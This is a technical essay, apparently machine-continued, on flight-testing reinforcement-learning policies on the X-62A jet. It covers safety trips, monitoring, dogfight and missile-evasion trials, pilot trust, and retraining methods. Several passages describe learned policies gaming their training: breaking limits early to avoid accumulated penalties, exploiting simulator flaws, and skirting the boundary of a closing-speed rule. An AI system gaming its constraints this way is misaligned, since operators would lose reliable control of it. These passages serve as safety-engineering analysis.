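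These settings would not suit every policy. The lowest load factor allowed was 0.2 g, which rules out even safe turns that use negative g. The backup manoeuvre assumes that the aircraft is upright, but the usual missile evasion on the X-62A began with a 180-degree roll. Once λ rises above zero, the flight no longer tests the policy alone, so the team needs to log λ and analyse those parts of the flight separately.

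Another option is to warn the crew. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes alerts for test pilots who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from past prediction errors. In the method's simplest form, engineers take n past runs, record how far each prediction was wrong, and use the k-th smallest error as the margin, where

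$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 past runs and α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. A new run's error will exceed this margin at most 5% of the time, as long as the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones. The guarantee does not hold if all 99 runs came from a simulator and the new one is a real flight.

### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

Two programmes shared the 12 flights of December 2022, according to the 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. AFRL's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and those from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme fought simulated dogfights. Engineers could switch from one agent to another in minutes. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the dogfighting agents.

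In *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), DARPA programme manager Ryan Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. He didn't say what the differences were.

Shield AI says pilots on its early flights found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot and suggested tying its closing speed to the distance from the target. Engineers built this into the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately. The reward may have had no term for what the pilots wanted, so the problem does not necessarily mean the simulator was wrong. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems in 2021. Heron's agent won the AlphaDogfight Trials with close head-on attacks.

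The team also had to add structural limits before the live flights. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but those simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft. The wins are therefore weak evidence of how the agents would perform within a real aircraft's structural limits.

Shield AI required its agents to win more than 90% of fights they started with an advantage and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. It also scored how smoothly they used the controls and how they used g. Agents that passed ran on the real aircraft's hardware on the ground before they flew.

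Kohler reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of software changes across 21 test flights. The War Zone says these took place in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, with engineers reprogramming the agents almost daily. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in three stages:

1. Defensive set-ups, in which the agent had to escape from the F-16.
2. Offensive set-ups, in which the agent attacked.
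3. Nose-to-nose set-ups, in which the aircraft flew towards each other.

This order makes sense because the human attacker could largely control the distance in the defensive set-ups. Nose-to-nose passes leave much less time to correct a mistake. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which was probably their closing speed. At that rate, they would close the 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew at Mach 2, which is probably a misreading of the same figure.

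Shield AI's rules called for at least 1,000 feet of separation. If the two aircraft were on a collision course at this speed and only one turned away, at 6.8 g, it would need about three seconds to open a 1,000-foot gap, during which they would close by about 5,300 feet. A limit based on current distance would act far too late, so the limit has to be based on the predicted closest approach.

According to Kohler, the safety pilots never used their switch to disengage the agent during the dogfights. An official in DARPA's video said that the agents broke no training rules. Both statements are encouraging, but they leave open whether an automatic trip ended any of the runs.

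Officials also withheld the win-loss record on national-security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. In May 2024, after about two dozen more such flights, Fortune reported that some agents were already beating human pilots, but it gave no figures. The flights are good evidence that agents can dogfight without colliding with the other aircraft, but much weaker evidence of how well they fight.

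### Have Remy

The Have Remy team wanted to know whether agents trained in simple, randomised simulations would fly the real aircraft the same way. Lockheed Martin began with dozens of agents, Wu told Aerospace America. The best moved from low-fidelity to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulations. At the high-fidelity stage, Test Pilot School students sat in the simulator's cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air.

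Choosing the best of dozens of agents tends to favour any that exploit a flaw in the simulator, though the more realistic simulations should have eliminated some of these.

At least five agents reached the final phase, which had about half a dozen flights. The crew loaded the agents onto a tablet, took off by hand, chose a scenario and an agent, and pressed "go". The run ended when the simulated missile hit, the agent dodged it, or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. The crew then took over and set up another run or landed.

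Because of these end conditions, the test has to include the handover to the crew. Wang's left turn ended in a dive, and an agent earns no reward for recovering from a dive after its run ends. The team should therefore predict the height and dive angle at which the crew will take back control.

Lockheed Martin says the agents flew over 100 test points and demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". Wang, Wu and a Lockheed Martin manager agreed that the transfer worked, but all three took part in the project. The company's account gives no figures for how closely the flights matched the simulations, how many missiles the agents evaded or how often the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters. If five agents shared 100 test points equally, each flew 20. An agent that completed all 20 without failing could still have a failure rate of up to 14%.

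The company also describes "novel AI monitoring algorithms" that measured how far the agents reproduced their simulated performance in flight. A flight test of a learned policy needs this measurement, but the company doesn't explain how the algorithms worked. It claims the project proved that agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time". The trips and the crew's ability to take over support the claim about control. The claim about understanding is harder to accept, because Wu, a fighter pilot, did not always recognise what the agent was doing.

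### What a real sensor changes

The X-62A and the F-16 exchanged data directly throughout the 2023 dogfights, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*. The agent therefore never had to find its opponent. In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* still listed real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things missing from X-62A tests.

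In the HAVE HEAT flights of April 2026, an infrared pod under the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet trainer and passed the data to an agent, which flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but doesn't define success or say how many the agent attempted.

A passive infrared sensor measures the direction of a target well but doesn't measure distance directly, so the agent has to work with an estimate. The simulation used to predict a test point therefore needs to include realistic sensor errors and moments when the sensor loses the target. The team needs to log the raw sensor data to tell whether a bad reaction came from the agent or from wrong sensor data. Separation limits should use a different source of position data, so that one sensor error can't affect both the agent and the system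 protecting the crew.

With real sensors, a policy may also fly new, unfamiliar manoeuvres. The roll and pull that keeps a target in a pilot's view can hide it from a sensor pod under the aircraft, so it could make sense for a policy that relies on the pod to keep the target below the aircraft instead.

### One test point, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an evasion agent is due to fly a test point in which a simulated missile approaches from the right.

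1. **Prediction.** Engineers run the exact version of the agent that will fly, from the planned starting conditions with small variations. They use one batch of runs to work out the expected path and 99 more to measure how far runs normally stray from it. On their scale, the 95th smallest deviation is 2.6. They also predict a lowest load factor of −1.2 g and write down the expected state at handover.
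2. **Abort limits.** The team sets a trip at −2.2 g, slightly inside the aircraft's own limit, and a calculated trip for the 10,000-foot floor. It also agrees when the crew will call off the run and what would end testing for the day.
3. **Run.** The crew flies to the starting conditions, confirms the agent's version and hands over control. The safety pilot may take over at any time. If they do so only because the manoeuvre looks odd, the team records the takeover as a finding about the manoeuvre, not as a broken limit.
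4. **Comparison.** Engineers overlay the flight on the predicted path. The X-62A's operators used similar overlays in 2001 to check that the jet was imitating another aircraft correctly, and Thurling and Landers say the full data was available one to two hours after landing. In this example, the deviation is 3.4 and the load factor reached −1.9 g.
5. **Debrief.** The crew describes the manoeuvre before seeing the plots, which could influence what they remember. Everyone then watches the cockpit video alongside the flight displays and graphs of commanded and actual values. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) used synchronised records of this kind to study how people's trust in an autonomous aircraft changed. Its teams had also flown every test in simulation first.
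6. **Decision.** The team applies rules that it wrote before the flight.

| Flight matched the prediction? | Stayed within limits? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Go on to the next, harder point |
| No | Yes | Stay at this level until the team can explain the difference |
| Yes | No | Stop, and find out why the team approved a point that it predicted would break a limit |
| No | No | Stop all flights with this agent until the team can explain what happened |

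The example falls in the second row. A single deviation of this size could be due to chance, since about five in 100 test points would exceed the 95th smallest deviation even with a perfect simulator. But the load factor was also well below the prediction, so the deviation is worth investigating.

The table leaves out whether the manoeuvre looked unfamiliar. If the simulator predicted a strange manoeuvre and the aircraft flew it within limits, that is evidence that the simulator works. A departure from the prediction is more worrying, even if the manoeuvre looks normal, because the predictions for the harder test points may be wrong too.

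### After an unexpected manoeuvre

To explain the manoeuvre, engineers need everything that entered and left the network, with accurate times. They also need the agent's version, the aircraft's motion, the state of the trips, and any random seeds used in the simulated scenario. They can then run three replays:

| Replay | If the result differs from the flight |
|---|---|
| Feed the logged inputs to the same agent on the ground and compare its commands | The fault probably lies in the onboard computer, the software version or the timing |
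| Feed the logged commands to the simulator and compare the motion | The simulator gets the aircraft or the air wrong |
| Let the agent fly the simulator from the same starting state | If the first two replays matched, look at the sensors, the simulated missile or small differences that grow over time |

In the example, the agent produces the same commands on the ground as it did in flight. But when engineers feed those commands to the simulator, the simulated aircraft reaches only −1.3 g. The real aircraft evidently responds more strongly to a push than the simulated one. After the engineers correct the simulator and let the agent fly it, the simulated aircraft reaches −1.9 g.

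The explanation is still provisional, because the engineers adjusted the simulator to fit this flight. They can test it by predicting a flight they did not use for the correction. They should also rerun the predictions for the remaining test points. Suppose the simulator now predicts that two of these points will go below −2.2 g. The team removes them from the plan, repeats the original point to check the new prediction, and continues only if it matches.

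If the engineers can't reproduce the manoeuvre, the team can repeat the test point with more height and a slower build-up, but it should not move on to a harder one. A change beyond the approved test plan should go back to the people who approved it. In the 2001 process for the aircraft, a technical review board and a safety review board gave that approval.

### The risk in updating a policy within hours

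Lockheed Martin says its engineers could recreate the agents' flight behaviour in simulation, then develop and test updates within hours. An AFRL official told the 412th Test Wing that the design of the safety trips let its team do the same without airworthiness or safety problems.

That argument works for changes to the agent, as long as the trips cover everything dangerous it could do, but not for changes to the trips themselves or to the software that passes commands to the aircraft. Kohler describes the 100,000 lines of changes as "flight-critical", while The Air Current reports that the trips stayed the same. Both can be true, but a team should state which layer each update affects and review changes to the protective layers much more slowly. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the HAVE HOLIDAYS project tested new rules to keep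 agents within limits set by their operators. Rules like these should not change overnight along with the agent.

Even when the trips work, a retrained agent may surprise a crew that expects it to fly as it did that morning. Crews may also load the wrong version, since they have loaded agents from a laptop beside the aircraft and sometimes after take-off. The onboard system should check the file's digital fingerprint against the version the team tested.

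The main obstacle to checking an update is likely to be the time engineers need to review the results, rather than computing time. Ten thousand simulated flights of one minute each would take about ten minutes on 100 copies of a simulator running at ten times real speed. But if 50 of those flights contain a manoeuvre that the old version did not fly, and an engineer needs three minutes to look at each, the review takes two and a half hours. A team that wants to fly again the same afternoon may be tempted to skip the review.

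The updated agent should also repeat some of the easier test points before it continues from where the old one stopped. If an agent passed its defensive and offensive set-ups on Monday and engineers retrained it overnight, it should repeat some of those set-ups on Tuesday before flying nose-to-nose.

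## Deciding whether to accept an unfamiliar manoeuvre or retrain the policy

Once a team has reproduced and explained an unfamiliar manoeuvre, someone has to decide whether the aircraft may keep flying it. Answering the following four questions in order is enough to decide most cases.

1. Does it break a limit? If so, the team retrains the policy or keeps it out of the conditions that lead to the manoeuvre, however well the manoeuvre works. Engineers who think the limit itself is wrong should take that up with whoever set it.
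2. Does its benefit survive realistic conditions? The team adds sensor noise, delay, a realistic control response and opponents that the policy did not meet in training. If the benefit disappears, there is nothing to set against the costs.
3. What does it cost in structural life, fuel, height and the crew's ability to keep working?
4. Can other people in the air anticipate it?

A team can accept a manoeuvre conditionally, for example only in airspace where no other aircraft are flying. A useless manoeuvre may not be worth removing if it is harmless and barely affects performance, because retraining could replace an oddity the team understands with one it doesn't.

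### What a push costs

The policy might fly a turn by pushing to −2 g, then pulling 6 g to recover from the resulting dive. The push is just inside the −2.44 g limit published in 2001 for the X-62A's experimental system.

Metal fatigue depends mostly on how far the load swings in each cycle. A common approximation is

$$\text{damage per cycle} \propto (\Delta n)^m$$

where Δn is the swing in load factor and m is somewhere around 4 for a metal airframe. Going from −2 g to 6 g is a swing of 8 g, while a pull from level flight to 6 g is a swing of 5 g. The push and pull-out together therefore do about (8/5)⁴ ≈ 6.6 times as much damage as the ordinary pull. That hardly matters if the aircraft does it once to escape a real missile, but it does if the policy does it on every training flight.

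The dive also leaves the aircraft lower. If it loses 4,000 feet and doesn't keep the speed it gained, climbing back at 200 feet per second takes 20 seconds of high power, and during that time the aircraft is poorly placed to defend against a second missile.

The pull-out is harder on the crew than the push. *Pulmonary Function Changes in Fighter Pilots* gives people's g tolerance without straining as between 3.6 and 5.6 g, and between 14% and 43% of pilots in various surveys reported having almost lost consciousness. In this manoeuvre, the pull comes straight after negative g, which can slow the heart, and the crew may not have braced for the pull.

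### Deciding on the left turn twice

The X-62A's left turn could end up in crewed or uncrewed aircraft. Defense One reports that Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, thinks the missile-evasion work could be used in a fully autonomous uncrewed aircraft or as a tool for pilots. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project's aim with that of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which protects crewed aircraft.

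Aerospace America doesn't report the turn's load factor or whether the turn defeated the missile, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the turn is the −2 g push described above, and in the team's most realistic simulation it evades 80% of missiles, compared with 74% for a pilot's roll and pull.

| Question | Crewed fighter | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Does it break a limit? | Not one of the aircraft's, but perhaps one set for the crew | No, provided that fuel and oil still reach the engine under negative g |
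| Does the benefit survive? | Yes, 80% against 74% | Yes, 80% against 74% |
| What does it cost? | Fatigue, height, and a crew who may be unfit to take over in the dive | Fatigue and height |
| Can others anticipate it? | Wingmen may misread the bank, and the crew can't brace without a warning | Wingmen may misread the bank |
| Decision | Retrain, or keep the push for emergencies and warn the crew | Accept it away from other aircraft |

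The two decisions differ mainly because of the handover, since the crew have to fly the aircraft out of the dive when the agent's run ends. If the push leaves the crew unable to do that with probability q, and the aircraft is then lost, the push is better than the pull only if

$$0.80\,(1-q) > 0.74, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < 7.5\%$$

With nobody on board, q is zero. For the crewed aircraft, a team could loosen the condition by also training the policy to fly the recovery, so that nobody has to take control in a dive.

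This comparison assumes a real missile. On a test or training flight the missile is simulated, so the crew bear the discomfort and risk without being any safer. A team might sensibly forbid the push in training and allow it in war, but then its pilots would first experience the manoeuvre in combat.

A crew may have to test a policy that is meant for an uncrewed aircraft. If the team retrains the policy to respect the crew's limits and removes those limits after the tests, the policy that enters service is not the one the crew tested. The team could avoid this by giving the policy its g limit as an input and varying that limit in training. A single network could then fly gently with people on board and harder without them, although good behaviour at −1 g would still not prove good behaviour at −2 g.

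### What other people in the air rely on

A wingman watches the leader's wings because an aircraft banks before its path curves. When the right wing drops, the wingman expects a right turn and starts to follow. But the X-62A dropped its right wing during its left turn.

The error grows quickly. Suppose the aircraft banks 45 degrees right and pushes to −2 g, while the wingman expects a 2 g pull at the same bank. Its lift is then equal and opposite to what the wingman expects, so its acceleration differs by 4 g. If we ignore the time the load takes to build up, the aircraft will be about 260 feet from where the wingman expected it after two seconds. That is more than half the 500 feet that pilots keep between aircraft in training.

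Controllers see an aircraft's position and height, which the radar updates every few seconds, but not its bank angle. They keep aircraft apart by assigning headings, heights or blocks of airspace. A push and a pull that lead to the same place look the same to them, but they need the aircraft to stay where they put it. Pilots of other traffic rely on right-of-way rules, and their collision-avoidance systems rely on models of how ordinary aircraft move. Those models could wrongly predict the path of a policy that dives at 3 g near an airway, even if a fighter pilot would find the dive unremarkable.

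To measure how well pilots anticipate the manoeuvre, the team can stop a recording one second before it begins, ask pilots to mark where the aircraft will be three seconds later, and compare their errors with those they make on human pilots' flights. Most of the clips should show ordinary flying, or the pilots will learn to expect something odd after every pause. The team should then show them ten examples of the manoeuvre and repeat the test. If their errors fall to the level for human pilots' flights, it may be easier to train wingmen to expect the manoeuvre than to retrain the policy.

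### What experiments have found about pilots' trust

DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* describes a programme designed for pilots who run the wider mission and leave the manoeuvres to the autonomy, without watching the flying. To find out whether pilots would accept this, the programme flew test pilots in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa and recorded their physical responses with cockpit sensors.

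In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots carry out a mission-management task in live flight while an agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers looked for signs of trust in how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working, and compared these with the pilots' questionnaire answers. They left open whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may have good reason to be confident in it, or may have stopped paying attention.

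Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, gives definitions, taken from Okamura and Yamada, that separate these cases. Let P_auto be the agent's real chance of success, P_man the pilot's own chance, and P_trust the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance:

$$\text{over-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}} \qquad \text{under-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$$

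If the agent evades 80% of missiles and the pilot would evade 74%, but the pilot believes the agent evades only 60%, the pilot will take over when it would be better to leave the agent in control. An unfamiliar manoeuvre could easily cause this by lowering the pilot's estimate of the agent's evasion rate (P_trust) without changing the actual rate (P_auto).

Pilots' opinions of an agent also depend on how difficult the opponent is. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2024), six Test Pilot School students rated how appropriate an agent's behaviour was in dogfights against opponents of three difficulty levels, and their ratings varied with the level. A human pilot flew the aircraft on the agent's directions and may have smoothed out abrupt manoeuvres. A team that collects such ratings should therefore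 use several opponents and, if it can, let the agent fly the aircraft itself.

Relying on questionnaires alone is risky. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) had 17 military aviators perform several simulated tasks at once and found that their reported trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it. A pilot who calls the left turn acceptable may still take over the controls when it happens.

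Distrust can also spread from one aircraft to others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment on this "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone lowers pilots' trust in the whole group. Experienced pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, which limits the effect. An odd manoeuvre by an uncrewed wingman can therefore reduce pilots' trust in other aircraft too, and the wingman's own flight log would not record that.

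Better displays may help. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guides how pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. Trust and task performance rose and workload fell, although the agents' control was only simulated. The higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little.

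Taylor's team built a display that is more relevant to the left turn. It shows the direction and strength of the aircraft's next manoeuvre some seconds ahead, and a voice warns of high g. The warning did not fully work when pilots evaluated the display in virtual reality, but the team expected it to be more useful in real flight. A policy that picks a new command ten times a second has no stored plan to display, so the software has to simulate the next few seconds, and the forecast may change with every decision. Taylor reports that the team had to make the information change more slowly so that people could follow it.

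These studies measured trust, attention and workload, but a pilot can trust an agent without being able to predict what it will do. Shield AI says it asked pilots after flights whether they could anticipate its agents' decisions, but it does not report their answers. In 2023 DARPA announced that flights to study trust would take place on the X-62A later that year, but the results do not appear to be public.

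### When it helps to be unpredictable

Being hard to predict has value against an opponent, and that value can be calculated. Suppose an enemy pilot must commit to an attack before seeing which way the aircraft will turn. The invented figures below are the aircraft's chances of escape.

| | Enemy expects a pull | Enemy expects a push |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pulls | 50% | 70% |
| Aircraft pushes | 65% | 35% |

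An aircraft that always pulls escapes half the time once the enemy has learned its habit. If it chooses randomly, pulling 60% of the time and pushing 40%, it escapes 56% of the time whatever the enemy expects. The team can weigh the gain of six percentage points in this example against the drawbacks of pushing.

But an unfamiliar manoeuvre can still be predictable. A policy that always pushes would surprise an enemy once, then escape only 35% of the time, which is worse than always flying like a pilot. Unfamiliarity also does not help against most missiles, because they steer by the target's measured motion rather than by what pilots usually do, so a push can evade them only through the flight path it produces.

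The aircraft's own side doesn't have to be as uncertain about its path as the enemy is. The aircraft can send its intended path to its wingmen over a data link, or each aircraft can keep to an agreed block of airspace and manoeuvre freely within it. But an enemy may jam the link, and a close formation leaves no room for separate blocks.

### Making the commands smoother

If the team decides to retrain, the best change depends on what is wrong. Jittery commands are the easiest problem to recognise, and the usual remedy is a reward that penalises changes in the commands. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026) describes a simulated recovery policy that stopped an aircraft's rotation but made its controls chatter, and attributes the chatter to the lack of such a penalty. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control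 of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) includes this penalty and also penalises commands close to the controls' limits. The second penalty discourages the fastest rolls, which use full control.

Mysore and colleagues put the penalty into the training objective itself, where the algorithm doesn't have to learn about it through the reward. Their method, called CAPS, replaces the usual objective J with

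$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar{s}_t)\rVert$$

The first penalty applies when the policy π gives different commands at successive moments, and the second when it gives different commands in the state s and in a slightly altered copy of it, s̄. The constants λ set the weight of each penalty. On a real drone, commands became 96% smoother. In simulation, the smoothing sometimes reduced the reward. With one training algorithm on a pendulum task, the oscillation score fell by 85%, but the average return worsened from −146 to −188.

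CAPS penalises a long, steady pull as heavily as a jitter of the same step size. For example, the command sequences (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0.2, 0, 0.2) both change by 0.2 at every step. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a variant, Grad-CAPS, that penalises differences between successive changes. In its simplest form, the penalty is zero for the steady pull and large for the zigzag. This suits an aircraft that often needs large control inputs in one direction.

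In *DAMPER*, Ko, Goo and Hong (2026) compared these methods on simulated tasks, training each five times. Their own method calculates separately which adjustment to the network would raise the reward and which would smooth the commands. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the smoothing adjustment that would lower the reward. The table shows results for a lunar lander and a one-legged hopping robot, both trained with the same algorithm.

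| Method | Lander's return | Lander's oscillation | Hopper's return | Hopper's oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 205.5 | 1.815 | 3,604 | 3.061 |
| CAPS | 246.1 | 0.634 | 2,928 | 1.730 |
| Grad-CAPS | 225.5 | 0.905 | 3,371 | 1.287 |
| DAMPER | 266.4 | 0.313 | Lower than with no smoothing | 0.240 |

Smoothing with DAMPER, a method designed to put the reward first, improved the lander's flying but worsened the hopper's performance. DAMPER protects the reward only one small adjustment at a time, and only as the training algorithm estimates it, so losses can still add up. A team can't assume that smoothing will preserve performance on its aircraft just because it did on another robot.

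The timing of the smoothness penalty may also matter. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with a weak penalty and strengthen it steadily, so that the policy learns the task before it has to fly smoothly. They report much less oscillation with no loss of performance, in simulation and on real hardware. These results suggest that a direct, growing penalty can remove jitter learned early in training, which Mysore and colleagues suspected agents fail to unlearn.

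Engineers can filter a policy's commands instead of retraining it, but the filter adds delay, and a policy trained without that delay may overcorrect. Mysore and colleagues found that filters gave inconsistent results when used with neural networks. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) cites work in which filtering a trained policy caused oscillations that never died out, and recommends combining a filter with smoothing in training.

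None of these methods is aimed at slow swings. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, the penalty on command changes had a weight of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for progress towards the target, but the rudder still swung. A slow swing incurs little of this penalty, and would incur even less if the penalty applied to changes in the command's rate of change. Smoothing also wouldn't remove the X-62A's left turn, which needs only one roll and one push. A penalty on roll rate could even encourage that turn, since the push can need less roll than the pull.

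### Putting limits into training

A limit on negative g would address the left turn directly. The simplest way to impose one is to cut off any command below, say, −1 g before it reaches the aircraft. The policy should train with the cut-off in place, or it will learn to rely on a stronger response than its commands will produce. The actual load can still overshoot the command, as it did in tests of the X-62A's protective system.

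Another way to enforce the limit is to end the training run when the aircraft breaks it, as Turkish Aerospace did at −2 g for its recovery system. This works if the policy loses future reward when the run ends. If the reward is mostly penalties, ending the run early avoids some of them. An aircraft that loses 1 point per second and would otherwise fly for 20 more seconds would score higher by breaking the limit at once, unless the penalty for doing so is more than 20 points.

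The third is constrained optimisation, in which training maximises the return J_R while keeping a measured cost J_C, such as the average time spent below −1 g, under a budget d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

In the common primal-dual version, training subtracts λJ_C from the return and adjusts the weight λ as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\}$$

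where η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under, so engineers choose a limit they understand instead of guessing a penalty. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization* applies the idea to how fast flight controls move. The budget is an average, however. A policy that spends 10 seconds below −1 g on one flight in 100 and none on the others averages 0.1 seconds, and would satisfy a budget of 0.2. For a limit that the aircraft must never break, the team also needs a cut-off on the commands or a monitor that overrides the policy in flight.

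### Turning pilots' advice on closing speed into a constraint

Pilots' advice led Shield AI to tie its agent's closing speed to the distance from the target. This comes from the company's own account, which includes neither the rule nor any measurements of the improvement.

A rule of this kind might be

$$v_c \le k\,(d - d_{\min})$$

where v_c is the closing speed, d the distance and d_min the closest permitted approach. An aircraft that follows it exactly slows down all the way in and never quite reaches d_min. To do so it must reduce its closing speed at a rate of k²(d − d_min), which determines how large k can be. With d_min at 1,000 feet, as in Shield AI's safety rules, and k at 0.08 per second, the aircraft may close at 160 feet per second from 3,000 feet and must slow at about 0.4 g. With k at 0.2 it may close at 400 feet per second, but would have to slow at 2.5 g, which is too much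 to expect of a throttle and airbrakes.

The rule also needs a condition for when it applies. Two fighters that meet head-on at 1,600 feet per second would break the gentler version at any distance under 21,000 feet, so applying it everywhere would rule out both the head-on attack that won the AlphaDogfight Trials and the nose-to-nose set-ups of 2023. Limiting it to attacks from behind would still allow them, but a policy might learn to approach from just outside whatever angle counts as "behind".

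### Learning from pilots' preferences

Pilots often know good flying when they see it without being able to write it down as a rule. In preference learning, they watch pairs of flights and say which they prefer, and a model works out a reward that would explain their choices. The usual assumption is that the chance of preferring flight j to flight i depends on the difference between their returns G:

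$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(G_i-G_j)/\beta}}$$

where β describes how inconsistent the pilots are. With β = 1 and a difference of 2, they would choose the better flight 88% of the time.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, express the learned reward as a tree of yes-or-no rules that people can read. Their method gives each flight a score that fits the preferences, then divides that score among the moments of the flight. It groups similar moments using rules on 30 measured quantities, such as distance or roll, and removes rules that add little. They trained a simulated jet on the tree and returned its new flights for comparison. On three tasks (joining another aircraft's path, chasing it and approaching a runway), the trees were competitive with neural-network rewards, which people cannot read.

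No pilot took part in those experiments, and formulas generated the preferences. These were error-free in the main tests, although Bewley and colleagues also tried noisier ones. The simulated jet made about one decision a second, too few to show jitter or how a roll begins. Real pilots' time is also scarce, which forced Toubman to cut down his instructors' review.

Pilots may also prefer manoeuvres they know, in which case the retrained policy will lose useful unfamiliar manoeuvres along with bad ones. A readable tree makes this easier to catch. If it lowers a flight's score for a hard pull after negative g, the pilots have probably identified a real problem. If it lowers the score for any right bank before a left turn, they may only be objecting to the style, although a wingman has reason to object too.

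### Following pilots' recorded flights

Another option is to reward the policy for reproducing a flight that a pilot has recorded. In their 2026 paper from Turkish Aerospace, Cilan and colleagues give the policy a moving target of roll, flight-path angle, heading and Mach number. With s as a scale that the engineers choose, each quantity earns

$$\frac{1}{1+e/s}$$

for an error e, so an error equal to s earns half the maximum. The reward also includes penalties for changing the aileron, elevator, rudder or throttle abruptly.

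The policies learned loops, barrel rolls and Immelmann turns (a half-loop followed by a half-roll) in simulations of the F-16 and the Hürjet jet trainer. The team saw similar learning with 27 other pilot-created trajectories. It claims that the policies match a professional pilot and says that test pilots helped evaluate them, but it reports no pilot ratings or error statistics. The test pilots worked for the company, and no policy flew a real aircraft.

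The method also has practical limits. The pilots flew at about 4,000 feet, and sideways manoeuvres such as the barrel roll became distorted at other starting heights unless the policy had trained at those heights. Longer manoeuvres accumulated more error. Tuning the training settings could take a week.

The team also drew some trajectories by hand to remove the small irregularities in a pilot's flying. Policies trained on these trajectories flew more smoothly, but people found them less human-like. Training a policy to fly more smoothly may therefore make its manoeuvres less familiar.

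Above all, tracking works only when someone knows in advance which manoeuvre is needed, and a missile-evasion policy has to choose one itself. It could choose from a library of recorded manoeuvres. Wingmen would then recognise each manoeuvre, and only the choice and timing might surprise them. But if the push evades more missiles, a policy limited to a library without it would lose that advantage.

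### Checking the retrained policy

Each of these changes can produce a new unfamiliar manoeuvre. Turkish Aerospace's recovery policy rolled upright in a different order after the team limited negative g. When the interceptor's designers stopped the elevator from swinging, the rudder started swinging instead.

| Change | What to look for | Where to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Late or weak reactions | Short-range threats that need full control |
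| Limit on negative g | Flying along the limit, or more violent use of another control | States in which the old policy pushed |
| Closing-speed rule | Weaving to lose speed, or approaching from an angle the rule doesn't cover | Gun attacks that start fast and close |
| Pilots' preferences | Flying that looks good on the display and does the task worse | The real measure of success, then a blind review by different pilots |
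| Recorded flights | Odd corrections when the aircraft is far from the recording | Other heights, speeds and weights |

Any retrained policy will differ a little from the old one, even if only the random seed has changed. The team should therefore train several policies with the change and several without it. If the push disappears from both groups, the change did not remove it.

The next check is how much the change has reduced performance. With 1,400 simulated engagements for each version and success rates near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so a drop of 3 points would be barely detectable. A team that runs only 100 engagements could easily miss a drop of that size, so seeing no difference would be weak evidence that performance has held up.

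The team then reruns the saved failures, searches again for dangerous manoeuvres, and repeats the checks against the pilot baseline, in the second simulator and on the ground using the aircraft's own computer. It also makes new predictions for the test points. The first flights should be at easier points and include the conditions that produced the original manoeuvre. The crew and any wingmen also need a new briefing, because the new policy may not behave as they learned to expect from the old one.

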